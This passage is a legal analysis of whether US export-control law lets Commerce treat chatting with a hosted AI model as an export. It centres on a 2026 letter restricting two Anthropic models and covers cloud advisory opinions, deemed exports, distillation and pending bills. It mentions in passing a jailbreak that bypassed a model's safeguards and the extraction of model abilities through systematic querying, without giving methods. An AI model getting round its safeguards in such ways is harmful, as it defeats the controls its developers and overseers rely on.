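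### Whether a model is an item

The government would have to classify the model as a commodity, software or technology, and the choice affects which parts of the June 12 letter have legal support.

According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule listed weights but did not address whether models are technology. To count as technology, a model would also have to be information for developing, producing or using some other item, and Lutnick didn't identify one.

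The other item could be the program that runs the weights. The weights are information that the program needs, but this version of the theory only repeats the weights theory. The other item could instead be the hacking tools that the model might help someone develop. A model can produce instructions for making such tools, but an ability to produce information isn't information. An engineer who knows how to write an exploit isn't technology either, though the EAR may cover what the engineer writes down.

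The EAR's definition of technology lists "models" among the forms that information can take, such as drawings and formulas. Mayer Brown traces the word's use in the definition back to at least 1996, so the drafters can't have had today's AI systems in mind.

A model is easier to classify as software than as technology, because software doesn't have to serve another item, and BIS called AI models "software programs" in the Diffusion Rule. The software doesn't have to be on the control list either, because § 744.22(b) applies to "any item subject to the EAR". But if Commerce calls the model software, its case against foreign users inside the United States is much weaker, because the deemed export rule covers source code but not object code, and a chat user sees neither.

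Commerce would also have trouble relying on § 4817, which covers only "technology". A court might read that word in its everyday sense, which includes software. But one of the section's exceptions distinguishes "a finished item" from its "associated technology", which suggests that Congress meant something narrower.

| How a court classifies the model | § 744.22(b) | § 4817(b)(1) | Deemed exports |
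|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Available | Available if the government has identified it as emerging or foundational | Possible |
| Source code | Available | Doubtful | Possible |
| Object code | Available | Doubtful | Not possible |
| A service | Not available | Not available | Not possible |

Only the first classification supports everything in the letter, but it describes a running model poorly. The most defensible answer is that a copy of a model is an item, or a bundle of items, because it consists of software and weights that someone can move and run elsewhere. A running service uses those items but isn't an additional item.

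The government could also look for an entry on the control list that covers the model. ECCN 4E091, the entry for weights, did not cover hosted access. A better candidate is ECCN 4D004, which covers software specially designed to generate, control or deliver exploits. The list controls precise lathes because of the parts they can make, and by analogy it could control a model because of the exploits it can write.

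The words "specially designed" in 4D004 are the obstacle to this theory, because Anthropic sells a general-purpose model that also translates, drafts letters and repairs web pages. A version trained mainly to attack computer systems would fit better. Even if 4D004 applied, it would not ban exports worldwide, because it requires no license for Canada or, under an exception, for many private customers elsewhere.

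BIS could write a new entry. Mayer Brown suggests ECCN 0Y521, a holding category, once the government has identified the technical features that concern it. The "Y" is a placeholder for the letter that identifies the kind of item, such as "D" for software or "E" for technology, so BIS would have to decide publicly which kind of item a model is.

### A rule on military intelligence and a ban on everyone

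Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a license for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia or other named countries. Lutnick used it to restrict exports to everyone. Mayer Brown considers a worldwide requirement on these grounds, regardless of end use, unprecedented.

The rule's text partly supports the government's position. It covers the named countries' military-intelligence users "wherever located", so it applies to an officer of Russia's GRU who opens an account in Toronto, even though Canada isn't on the list. Public reports of the models' hacking abilities also provide a factual basis for the finding of risk, as Mayer Brown accepts.

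The government would do better to rely on who the users are than on what they do. The rule covers any export to a military-intelligence user, but breaking into a power company's network often isn't a military-intelligence "end use" because such a use has to involve military items. According to Harvard Law Review, Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence end uses the models made possible. The House members asked him for the factual basis of the finding.

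The rest of § 744.22 shows that the rule is poorly suited to the general public. A license applicant must give BIS all known information about the military-intelligence user or use. For the Canadian shop owner, Anthropic would have had nothing to report, and BIS would still have applied its usual presumption of denial. The same presumption would have applied to a license for Anthropic's own engineers.

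The best reply is that diversion can start anywhere. A Chinese intelligence unit can buy access from a reseller in Singapore, or open an account with a Canadian's passport and a rented server in Vancouver. If the ban covered only the named countries, the unit would route its requests through a country not on the list.

BIS's 2025 entry for model weights also applied to every country, but it made allowances for allied companies and permanent staff, while the June 12 letter made none.

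Section 4817 names no countries, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. When Commerce sets the level of control for an emerging technology, it must consider which countries the United States already restricts and who the likely users are. It must at least require a license for embargoed countries and may go further. Congress also allowed Commerce to exempt ordinary sales of a finished item that a company generally offers to its customers, which could describe Fable. Commerce didn't have to grant that exemption, but it should be able to explain why Canada needed the same treatment as Russia.

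The risk of diversion could justify a freeze of a few days while Anthropic checked its accounts and resellers. It is a weaker reason for an indefinite ban on all foreigners, because someone with a false identity can also pose as an American. An order requiring identity checks and limiting resale would have addressed the risk more directly.

### Bad drafting or a narrow aim

*Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* (Phillips-Robins, 2026), written by a former Commerce adviser after the letter's full text came out, calls the letter "legally deeply flawed". Its first objection is that there was no "export" to restrict. Lutnick's letter prohibited exports, reexports and transfers of the models. If hosted access is none of these, Anthropic could have kept serving foreigners without violating the letter. Testing this reading would have been dangerous for the company, since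 Lutnick had threatened criminal as well as civil penalties.

McGuire, who hadn't seen the letter, told Schneider that there were probably ways to regulate access through a programming interface, though it was unclear how this order did so. One way would have been § 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts support by U.S. persons even when nothing is exported. That section would have given Lutnick a firmer basis for a narrower order, but Mayer Brown doesn't list it among the grounds he cited.

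McGuire also recalled that the Biden administration generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the deemed export rule because it worried about the effect on business in the United States. Commerce therefore knew how to restrict exports abroad without shutting out foreign staff at home, and Lutnick either chose to leave out that exemption or overlooked it.

A more charitable reading, which Mayer Brown offers as the narrower of two, is that BIS was concerned only with the models' offensive abilities and did not mean to claim jurisdiction over AI models in general. The events fit this reading well. Lutnick named two models with unusual hacking abilities, acted after a report that Fable's safeguards had failed, and lifted the order after Anthropic improved the safeguards.

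The narrow reading probably describes what the government wanted, but it doesn't match the wording of the license requirement, which an exporter has to follow. Lutnick restricted the models for every purpose, including translation and web design. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS also described the concern as the "dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global.

The broader reading would affect many more companies. Mayer Brown warns that if access to a model counts as an export of the model, BIS could apply the same reasoning to other AI-driven cloud products, especially security tools that find software flaws. A company might also need licenses for foreign employees who maintain its AI infrastructure.

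### The four cases with and without a letter

If the whole-model theory is correct, a chat with a foreigner is an export, but not necessarily an illegal one. Whether it needs a license still depends on the control list, the catch-all controls and any letter from BIS.

| | With a letter like the one of June 12 | With no letter or list entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Case A**, the foreign engineer in California | A license to open the weights or use the model | Usually no license |
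| **Case B**, the Canadian shop owner | A license, which BIS presumes it should refuse | No license |
| **Case C**, the machine-tool design | A license for any answer, sensitive or not | No license for access, though the answer may need one |
| **Case D**, the reseller | A license before the provider serves the reseller at all | A license if the provider knows whom the reseller serves |

The theory is most useful in Case D. It makes every session an export of an item, so § 744.22 covers even a newspaper summary for a Chinese military-intelligence body once the provider knows who the customer is. If the provider has received a letter, it needs a license even without that knowledge, because the reseller is a foreign company and any sale to it requires one.

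In Case C, the letter is too broad and too narrow. It restricts even a harmless answer from Fable, but it doesn't restrict the machine-tool design if the design comes from a model that Lutnick didn't name. The result in Case A became stranger after June 26, when a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos without a license but still needed one for Fable, the version with more safeguards.

### What a negotiated withdrawal is worth

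Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, as HSF Kramer notes, so the government never had to defend the theory in court. In the June 30 letter, Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, according to Cyber Security News (2026). He did not concede that Commerce had lacked the power to require one.

He also kept the option of reimposing the requirement. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter gave no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and that the exact terms of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed. The firm still regards the episode as a concrete precedent for software.

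The letter is a weak legal precedent. The government could tell a court that Commerce has already treated access to a model as an export, but Commerce did so for only 18 days, in a letter to one company, and didn't explain how the model was an item. Anthropic complied under threat of prosecution, which doesn't show that it agreed with Commerce's position. The general rule that BIS issued in November 2026 concentrated on chips.

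The practical precedent is much stronger, because developers now know that Commerce can take a model offline before any judge considers the law. Spencer Fane reports that on June 26, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at the government's request.

Anthropic has also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer takes to be a response to the order. If the company can now sort its users by nationality, it could obey a second order by cutting off only foreigners. That order would do less damage in the United States, so the government would be under less pressure to withdraw it.

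## Whether using a hosted model is an export

When the Canadian shop owner in Case B asks a model to repair a web page, a prompt goes to a server in the United States and an answer comes back. The four theories differ mainly on whether the law would treat the model itself as having gone to Canada too. The whole-model theory depends on this, but the weights theory does not, because it covers only copies of the weights. The output and support theories are meant to avoid the question by focusing on the answer or on the help the company gives.

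The legal test depends on where the user is. For a user abroad, the government has to show that the company sent an item out of the United States. For a foreign person inside the country, it has to show that the company released technology or source code. The June 12 letter covered both groups, so the government would have to meet both tests to defend the whole letter.

### Three opinions on cloud computing

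BIS faced a similar problem with cloud computing long before anyone sold access to a large language model. When companies asked how the EAR applied, BIS replied in advisory opinions, which are letters that apply the regulations to the facts a requester describes.

BIS (2009) considered a service that let customers store data or run programs on the provider's computers, without the provider being able to see what they were running. It concluded that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The EAR could still apply to any software or unpublished instructions for using the service that the provider sent to customers. By the same reasoning, an AI company exports its phone app when someone in Toronto downloads it, but does not export the model that the app connects to.

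BIS added that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality, since the service was outside the EAR. It also said that § 744.6, the section on support by U.S. persons, still applied if the provider knew that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. BIS therefore accepted in 2009 that a cloud service can be forbidden support without being an export, which is the basic distinction behind the support theory.

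Another part of the opinion poses a problem for the output theory. BIS held that the provider was not the exporter of data resulting from a customer's use of the machines, because the customer received the main benefit. A foreign customer could not be the exporter either, since the EAR's definition requires an exporter to be in the United States. In Case C, the AI company could cite this to argue that it did not export the machine-tool design. The comparison is weak, though, because the customers in 2009 supplied their own data and the provider supplied only computing capacity. In Case C, the design information comes from the provider's model.

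BIS issued the second opinion, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", on January 11, 2011, according to its list of *Advisory Opinions*. A cloud provider employed foreign network administrators who might see controlled technology that customers had stored on its servers. BIS held that because the provider was not an exporter, it was not making a deemed export to these employees. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that giving a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed export even if the person giving access is not an exporter in the ordinary sense, which is why the rule uses the word "deemed".

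That objection seems right, and the opinion has little to do with access to a model. It could help an AI company whose foreign employees read users' prompts, since a prompt might contain a controlled drawing. It doesn't help in Case A, where the weights belong to the laboratory, not to a customer. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) noted that the first two opinions covered a limited range of situations and put the burden of compliance on the cloud user.

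The third opinion is the closest precedent for a hosted model. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerns an online store whose customers used complete software applications on the seller's servers without downloading them. BIS held that there was "no export of software". The foreign user sends data to the server, which processes it and returns the result, much as when someone types a prompt into a chatbot.

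The requester had also asked about foreign government users of certain encryption software on the control list. BIS replied that there was no basis for a license requirement if the software stayed on a server in the United States. So using a program remotely was not an export of it, even when the program was listed and the user was a foreign government. If BIS treated a model as software and applied this opinion, the shop owner's use of the model would not be an export of the model.

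The opinion also includes the reservation that there "may be export of technology" when the results go back to the user. The output theory therefore remains possible, but the reservation doesn't support the whole-model theory, because any technology exported would be in the results.

These opinions have less force than a regulation. BIS wrote each about particular facts and warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. A modern model also contributes far more to the result than a rented server or an ordinary application does, but this matters mostly for whether an answer contains controlled technology. It gives no reason to think that the software behind the answer has moved. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS has historically found no export when foreigners used hosted software,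 as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

The government regulates cloud services under other laws. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that an American provider with a user in Iran might not be exporting software, in BIS's view, but could still violate Treasury sanctions by exporting a service. Treasury's Russia sanctions also cover certain "cloud-based services", as Harvard Law Review notes. Those sanctions rest on a different statute, which gives the President power over transactions with foreigners. The government can therefore restrict remote access under a law that covers services, but that doesn't make a service an export under ECRA.

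### What a release has to reveal

The 2014 opinion concerned foreign users of a U.S. server. For a foreign student in Boston, the government would need to show a release, which would be hard because under BIS's 2016 definition an inspection counts only if it "reveals" technology or source code. Harvard Law Review quotes BIS's explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily enough, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release.

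Suppose a foreign engineer has a key to a cabinet of controlled drawings but never opens it. The engineer has only potential access, so the employer has made no deemed export. If the engineer opens the cabinet and studies the drawings, that is a release.

The student in Boston doesn't fit either half of this example. The student actually uses the model, so the access is more than potential. But that use doesn't reveal the weights, architecture or source code, however long it continues. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such an exchange as a release of the model's technology.

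The government could reply, correctly, that users learn a great deal about what the model can do. But knowledge of a product's performance isn't normally the information someone needs to build it. An aircraft passenger, for example, learns how the aircraft performs without receiving its drawings. If a user got the model to print its developer's unpublished training methods, that answer might well be technology. If so, the developer would have released the methods under the output theory, but other users' ordinary chats would still not be releases.

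BIS's rule on passwords doesn't change this, because it applies only to a password that someone uses to cause a release. A password for the server that stores the weights could be used that way, but a login for the chat service only lets the user send prompts and read answers.

### Copying a model through its answers

The best argument that using a hosted model can amount to an export relies on distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. If the prompts cover enough of the original model's abilities, the new model may acquire many of them, even with a different architecture and different weights.

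Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to argue that access is equivalent to release because users can copy a model's abilities by querying it. Anthropic has frequently warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted abilities from its models through systematic querying. If a Chinese laboratory can get much of what Fable can do without seeing its weights, then keeping the weights in California protects less than it seems to. The argument is also a response to the objection that a chat reveals nothing about the model, because millions of answers can together teach another model to behave similarly, even though a single answer may reveal almost nothing.

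The argument is much stronger for bulk use than for ordinary use. Suppose a distiller needs ten million answers. A shop owner who sends 20 prompts a day would need almost 1,400 years to collect them, while someone with 10,000 accounts, each sending 50 prompts a day, would need 20 days. The provider can look for this kind of bulk use. The risk could therefore justify limits on volume, checks on groups of related accounts, or a license requirement for customers who want to train on the answers, but it is a poor reason to treat a request to repair one web page as an export of the whole model.

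Distillation also transfers only the abilities that appear in the model's answers. If Fable's safeguards block requests for working attacks, a distiller will collect few examples of such attacks. A jailbreak weakens that protection, especially if it works thousands of times before the provider notices. But Anthropic described the June 2026 bypass as working only on narrow tasks, and a bypass like that would yield a narrow set of examples.

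The Harvard Law Review essay answers the distillation argument by comparing models to ordinary software under the EAR. An engineer who has a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, can sometimes reconstruct its source code, though the process is difficult and inefficient. The deemed export rule nevertheless excludes object code. The essay argues that if the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't make providing object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make providing access to a model a release either.

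The comparison understates the case against the government in one respect. Someone who receives object code has a complete working copy of the program and can study it offline indefinitely, while a chat user has no copy of the model and can lose access if the provider closes the account. Reverse engineering also aims to recover the program's own source code, whereas distillation produces a different model that behaves similarly. If giving a foreign colleague in California a program's object code isn't a deemed export, letting that colleague query a hosted model looks even less like one.

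The comparison has limits, though. BIS expressly excluded object code from the deemed export rule, but it did not adopt a general principle that information stops being controlled when it takes a lot of work to extract. BIS also classified model weights as technology in 2025, so the exclusion for object code might not apply to a model. If distillation is cheap and reliable enough for competitors to use routinely, it is also a more serious risk than the occasional reconstruction of a program's source code.

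The comparison also works only inside the United States, since sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For the shop owner in Canada, an AI company therefore has to rely on the simpler argument that it hasn't sent the model. BIS held the same about hosted software in 2014.

A narrower version of the distillation argument fits the regulations better. A large collection of answers, selected for training, could be information necessary for developing a new model. If the answers are unpublished, the provider may then have exported technology to the distiller. It would be hard to show that the answers were "necessary", however, when the distiller could have used many other training examples. Because the control list has no entry for models, the technology would probably be unlisted too, so the provider would need a license only under a catch-all control or a letter from BIS. The argument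 also concerns the answers, so it belongs to the output theory and does not affect the shop owner.

In its 2025 rule on weights, BIS addressed a related risk, that someone could reconstruct a model's weights through its interface. It treated this as a security problem, not as a reason to restrict hosted access.

### A bill to regulate remote access

A House bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would give Commerce explicit power over remote use by amending ECRA to cover "remote access" as well as exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network connection to access an item from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

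The bill adds remote access as a separate entry in the list of things the President may control and gives Commerce a separate power to regulate it. It also adds remote access to ECRA's provisions on licensing and penalties. Civil liability could extend to careless access, since the definition includes access on a "negligent" basis, but the bill would not lower the level of intent prosecutors must prove in a criminal case.

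Although the sponsors talked mostly about chips, the bill covers any item subject to ECRA. If a model's weights and software are items, using them through a chat window would fit the definition fairly well. Commerce could then require licenses for the Canadian shop owner and the foreign student in Boston, as long as the server was in a different place from the user. The bill would provide most of the legal authority that the whole-model theory now lacks.

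Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, described the bill in the debate as narrower than its text. According to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), he said remote access meant access by "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The bill contains no such list and refers only to "a foreign person". Baumgartner also said the bill could address, for example, access to tools for offensive cyber operations, which is closer to the concern about Mythos than access to rented chips is.

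The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. All the opponents were Republicans, as Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) reports. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed it there in August 2026. The same committee has a companion bill that Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. Congress could also add the text to a larger bill, which is how it widened BIS's power over U.S. persons in 2022.

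An AI company could cite the bill against the June 12 letter, arguing that Congress would hardly need to add remote access throughout ECRA if the statute already let Commerce treat remote use as an export. The bill's sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, told the House that under existing law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Members of Congress were still describing a gap after the letter. On June 26, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) quotes Gottheimer as saying that adversaries could get around export controls by "simply renting what they can't buy".

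This is useful evidence of how legislators understood the law, but weak evidence of what the law means. Congress enacted ECRA in 2018, and one chamber's later opinion can't change what both chambers passed then. Legislators also propose bills to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have. Representative Gabe Amo, who supported the bill, told the House only that current laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access, so they could still cover it implicitly. The Senate's inaction is just as hard to interpret, because some senators may oppose the new power, others may think BIS already has it, and the committee may have had other priorities. Courts generally give little weight to bills that haven't passed, for similar reasons.

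The bill's wording is more informative than the fact that it hasn't become law. Its drafters named remote access separately from exports, reexports and transfers, which suggests that they did not consider it to be any of the three. That is consistent with BIS's own opinions, which are better evidence because BIS wrote them to interpret the regulations it enforces.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

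BIS dealt with part of this problem in November 2026 without waiting for the Senate. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that, since November 2023, companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries have needed a license to receive advanced chips, even at their offices elsewhere. But a Shanghai company that could not buy chips for a Norwegian subsidiary without a license could rent the same chips from a Norwegian data center.

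The new § 744.24 requires a license to export, reexport or transfer the chips if the person doing so knows they will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case and calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls".

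The license requirement applies above a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. About 760 H100s together reach the threshold.

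Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together toward the threshold if they share resources and balance work as a unit. If the Shanghai company rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, the combined total of about 12.7 million TPP exceeds the threshold, although neither site would exceed it alone.

The rule also applies when a data center changes its customers. If a Norwegian operator bought its chips to serve European banks and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to the Shanghai company, it needs a license for the change in use. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to get a license, or they may "face future export restrictions".

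BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The result for a given group of chips therefore depends on where the chips are, who uses them and what for:

| What the Shanghai company does | Result under § 744.24 |
|---|---|
| Rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a general AI model | The chips need a license |
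| Rents 500 H100s in Norway for the same purpose | Below the threshold |
| Rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to recommend products to shoppers | Exempt |
| Rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia to train a general AI model | Apparently no license, because nobody exports the chips |
| Sends prompts to an American model running in Virginia | Apparently no license, for the same reason |

The fourth row shows most clearly that BIS controls the movement of the hardware or a change in its use. BIS considers remote access when deciding whether that movement or change needs a license. The Shanghai company uses the chips remotely and gets the same computing power whether they are in Virginia or Norway. If remote use were itself an export of the chips, renting the ones in Virginia would be an export too.

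BIS had used a similar method for years. Its 2009 opinion discusses a license exception for exported computers that barred nationals of five countries from using them, even remotely. This restriction could still apply to a computer after its owner put it into a cloud service that was outside the EAR. However, BIS found the restriction impractical where a customer's work moved among many machines. Owners of exported hardware can therefore have duties about who uses it without each use being an export.

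BIS's summary of the November rule does not redefine "export" to include remote access, and it lists no new license requirement for access to an AI model. Wiley concludes that the rule does not "entirely upend" the position BIS took in its advisory opinions but considerably narrows what that position leaves unregulated. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair Moolenaar welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years.

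Five months after the Anthropic letter, BIS had an obvious opportunity to say in a general rule that access is an export, but the control it described was on chips. A government lawyer could answer that BIS doesn't have to use all of its power in every rule. The rule also isn't a clear admission that remote access used to be lawful, because Morrison Foerster reports that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" in it about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. Still, given the rule, the opinions and the definition of release, the better reading of the present regulations is that ordinary use of a hosted model is not an export.

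An AI company could still fall under § 744.24 if it runs its model abroad. Suppose the Shanghai company sends an American model enough prompts to keep 800 H100s in Norway busy. BIS says the rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power and is concerned with power for "training or running" advanced models, so the data center might need a license. The AI company could reply that its customer receives answers and never controls a chip. It is also unclear how to apply the threshold when thousands of customers share the same machines. Even if BIS won that argument, the license would be for the chips in Norway, and the AI company could apparently avoid the requirement by answering the same prompts from Virginia.

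## Whether a private letter is enough

Even if a court accepted that a chat with a foreigner exports the model, the government would have to show that the export needed a license. No entry on the control list required one. The requirement came from an is-informed letter that Commerce sent to one company and did not publish. BIS has clear authority to send such letters and has done so for years, but it is less clear that a letter can impose a requirement as broad as this one.

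### Four ways to require a license

The slowest way to impose a control is to propose a new entry on the control list, take public comments and publish a final rule. BIS proposed controls on hacking tools in 2015 and did not adopt a revised version until 2021. An interim final rule is faster because BIS can put it into effect before taking comments. BIS used one in January 2025 to add model weights to the control list.

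A third option is the temporary category 0Y521. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) for items that warrant control but fit no existing entry, such as emerging technologies. To add an item, Commerce needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments and a finding that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or that foreign policy reasons justify the control. Exporters then need a license for every country except Canada, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

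A 0Y521 control lapses after a year. BIS can normally extend it twice, and only if the government has proposed an international control on the item. The head of BIS can extend it further for national security or foreign policy reasons.

The fourth way is the is-informed letter.

| Method | Speed | Who can read it | Who must comply | What BIS needs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed and final rule | Months or years | Everyone | Every exporter | A description of the item, and a round of comments |
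| Interim final rule | Immediate once BIS has drafted it | Everyone | Every exporter | A description of the item |
| 0Y521 entry | Immediate once three departments agree | Everyone | Every exporter | A finding of military or intelligence advantage, or a foreign policy reason |
| Is-informed letter | The same day | The recipient | The recipient | Usually a finding of unacceptable risk |

The letters have a basis in ECRA, which requires Commerce to maintain processes for informing people that they need a license, "either individually by specific notice" or by amending a regulation (50 U.S.C. § 4813(a)(15)). This probably lets Commerce create a license requirement by letter, because the clause treats a notice as an alternative to an amendment, and an amendment can create a requirement. A company could argue that the clause only lets Commerce announce a requirement that another provision has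 already created.

The government has a weaker statutory basis for the support theory. Section 4813(e) lets Commerce notify U.S. persons that an activity needs a license, but only for activities connected with nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons and a few related projects. Because it doesn't mention military intelligence, a letter telling an AI company to stop serving a foreign intelligence unit would have to rest on ECRA's more general wording.

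### What BIS normally puts in a letter

BIS sends companies several kinds of warning, and most of them impose no license requirement. In a "red flag" letter, for instance, BIS tells a company that a customer may have diverted earlier shipments, and the company has to resolve the doubt before it ships again.

An is-informed letter goes further. It covers "specific items going to specific entities or destinations", or specific activities of U.S. persons, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024). The letter states what needs a license, how BIS will review applications and how to apply. Ignoring it carries the same penalties as ignoring a published rule.

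Nobody outside the government knows how many of these letters BIS has sent. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* described them as rare in 2022, while Just Security wrote in 2026 that Commerce used them fairly regularly for chips. BIS may have sent them more often between those years. But outsiders know about many of the letters only because the recipient had to tell its shareholders, so letters to privately held companies, or about small amounts of business, are probably missing from the record.

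### From one customer to a whole country

An older letter about software shows the traditional form. In November 2021, BIS wrote to Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, about a single Chinese customer. According to a Justice Department filing, BIS had found an unacceptable risk that the customer was a front for the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university, or was otherwise helping it evade a license requirement.

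The next year, BIS used letters to restrict a product. Nvidia and AMD, the two leading American designers of AI chips, disclosed the restrictions on August 31, 2022 (Fortune 2022). Nvidia's filing, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*, listed the A100 and the forthcoming H100. The restrictions also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The stated risk was military use in China and Russia. Nvidia told investors it could lose up to $400 million in sales.

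BIS published general controls on advanced chips that October, about five weeks after the disclosures. This fits Just Security's observation that letters often come before public rules.

In April 2025, BIS restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold in China. Nvidia (2025) disclosed that it needed a license to send the H20 to China, other arms-embargoed countries, or companies headquartered in any of them. The requirement also covered chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The government said the risk was that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days after the first notice, it told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely.

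### The chip-design letters of 2025

The closest precedent for a letter about software came a month later. On May 23, 2025, BIS told Cadence that it needed a license for chip-design software and technology covered by two control-list entries, ECCNs 3D991 and 3E991. According to Cadence's *Form 8-K* (2025), the requirement applied if any party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. Synopsys (2025), a competitor, received a letter on May 29 and suspended its financial forecasts the same day. Siemens confirmed that BIS had contacted it too.

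*BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, describes the letters as a new use of the tool. BIS had traditionally named particular customers, but now it treated China itself as the risk. The 2022 chip letters had already moved partly in that direction.

Kirkland & Ellis also noted that the letters did not affect software already installed in China. BIS had restricted only new transfers and the services that went with them, so a chip designer in Shanghai could keep using the program on its own computers but could not get updates or patches from the American supplier. A Fable subscriber has no installed copy, so the June 2026 letter ended the subscriber's use of the model.

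BIS withdrew the requirements on July 2, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) reported that Washington and Beijing were carrying out an agreement to ease restrictions on each other. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) reported that BIS also lifted restrictions on energy companies that week.

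BIS justified the chip-design letters by citing an unacceptable risk of military use, which a trade deal doesn't obviously reduce. While the letters were still in force, Kirkland & Ellis linked them to the negotiations over rare earth minerals and said the administration might retract them if relations improved. A finding of risk in such a letter may therefore be sincere and still be used as leverage in negotiations, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

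### Where the June 2026 letter departs from the record

| Letter | Item | Restricted recipients | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022, Nvidia | A100, H100 and chips of similar performance | China and Russia | Military use there |
| April 2025, Nvidia | H20 and chips of similar bandwidth | China, other arms-embargoed countries and companies headquartered there | A supercomputer in China |
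| May 2025, chip-design firms | Software and technology under two ECCNs | Parties in China and Chinese military end users anywhere | Military use in China or by its military |
| June 2026, Anthropic | Two models, by product name | Every foreign country and every foreign person | Military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern |

The recipients restricted by the first three letters roughly match the risk. Many Chinese companies have nothing to do with the military, so even those letters restricted far more people than posed a danger, but BIS's choice to restrict China as a whole is understandable. In the last row, the risk comes from a few countries, but the restriction covers every country.

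Nvidia and Cadence could also work out which of their products needed a license. Nvidia could compare a new chip with the A100 or the H20, and Cadence could look up its products on the list. Anthropic had nothing to compare a successor to Fable with. When BIS restricted AI chips in 2022 and design software in 2025, it also wrote to the main competitors so that no supplier could simply take over the lost business. No other AI developer is known to have received a letter like Anthropic's.

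The government can answer that BIS had been widening these letters for years, from one customer to two countries and then to companies headquartered in a group of countries, wherever they operated, and that each step was new at the time. The 2024 guidance describes BIS's usual practice but doesn't bind the agency, and § 4813(a)(15) doesn't limit a notice to particular destinations. This is a fair argument about the form of the letter, but it doesn't settle whether the two provisions Lutnick cited can support the letter's contents. Those provisions are § 744.22(b), which allows a letter about "specific exports", and § 4817 of ECRA, which has its own procedure.

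### What § 4817 requires

In § 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, Congress told the President to set up a process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies," but did not define "emerging" or "foundational" technically. A technology qualifies if it is essential to national security and isn't already among certain critical technologies that other provisions cover, such as items on the State Department's Munitions List.

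The process has to be a "regular, ongoing interagency process" in which the President coordinates with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies as appropriate. The agencies must use several sources, including classified intelligence and the views of outside advisory committees. They must also consider three things:

- how far foreign countries have developed the technology;
- how export controls might affect its development in the United States;
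- how well the controls would limit its spread abroad.

Finally, the process must include a period of public notice and comment.

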